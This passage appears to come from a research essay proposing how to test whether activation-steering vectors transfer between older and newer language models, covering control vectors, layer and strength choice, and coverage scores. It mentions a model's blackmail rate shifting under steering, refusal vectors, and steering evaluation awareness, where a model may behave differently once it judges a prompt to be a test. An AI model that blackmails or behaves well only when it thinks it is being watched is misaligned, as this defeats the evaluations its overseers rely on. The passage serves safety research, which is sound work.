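A test of whether vectors work on later models should use an older and a newer model with similar scores on the same benchmarks. It should also include two equally capable models of the same age from different developers. If vectors transfer as badly between those two as between the older and newer models, the problem is separate training, not age. K2-Horizon 7B and Qwen3-8B would be a convenient pair if their abilities are close enough, because researchers could also try the raw vector.

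On the new model, the researchers would measure behaviour without steering and then with each of these:

- the old vector, unchanged
- the old vector, converted with a learned map
- a vector re-extracted with the original contrast pairs
- comparison vectors from unrelated contrast pairs, some converted from the old model and some computed on the new one

The comparison vectors have to go through the same steps as the vectors they are compared with, because a map can add its own errors. The GLM-5 result, where sentences about a bookshelf changed the blackmail rate, shows why random vectors are not enough.

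The researchers would also have to choose the layer and strength separately for each model. In Armstrong and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B responded to its own refusal vector three quarters of the way through its layers but not at the halfway point. Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite. A vector applied at the old model's depth could therefore fail even if the new model has a direction that works at a different depth.

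A fair way to set the strength is to allow every vector the same loss of fluency. The researchers would increase each vector's strength on a separate set of prompts until the coherence score fell by, say, 5%, then use that strength in the main test. They should also test an unrelated ability, such as maths, because steering can damage a model's reasoning while its sentences remain fluent.

The researchers should measure every effect from the unsteered model and count the re-extracted vector's effect as 100%. Suppose the behaviour occurs in 20% of unsteered answers, 22% with the old vector unchanged, 55% with the converted vector and 70% with the re-extracted one. The converted vector raises the rate by 35 points and the re-extracted one by 50, so the converted vector keeps 70% of the effect. The unchanged vector keeps 4%. If 19 comparison vectors give rates between 15% and 28%, the converted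 vector's effect is unlikely to be a general disturbance. If the re-extracted vector reached only 23%, the researchers could conclude little about transfer, because a difference of one or two points would greatly change the share kept.

If the re-extracted vector works and the converted one doesn't, the new model has a usable direction, but the map has lost it or produced a different one. Armstrong and colleagues check the map beforehand with a coverage score from 0 to 1, which uses the old model's activations to estimate how much of the vector lies along directions that the fitting texts cover. For refusal, transfers scoring at least 0.95 kept 99% of the effect on average, and those scoring below 0.8 kept 4%. If the score is high and the converted vector still fails, the two models probably don't correspond in a simple way for that concept.

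Testing one behaviour on one pair of models would be weak evidence, because transfer between two Gemma models varied so much by language. But adding pairs helps less than it seems to, because the same models appear in several of them. When Armstrong and colleagues accounted for this overlap, their margins of error became two to three times as wide.

For evaluation awareness, the test needs two sets of contrast pairs, one that changes only a prompt's format and one that changes only its context. It should measure both whether the model calls the prompt a test and what the model does when it can misbehave. If the format vector changes the old model's behavior and only the context vector changes the new model's, the concept has changed, and improving the map won't restore the old vector's effect.
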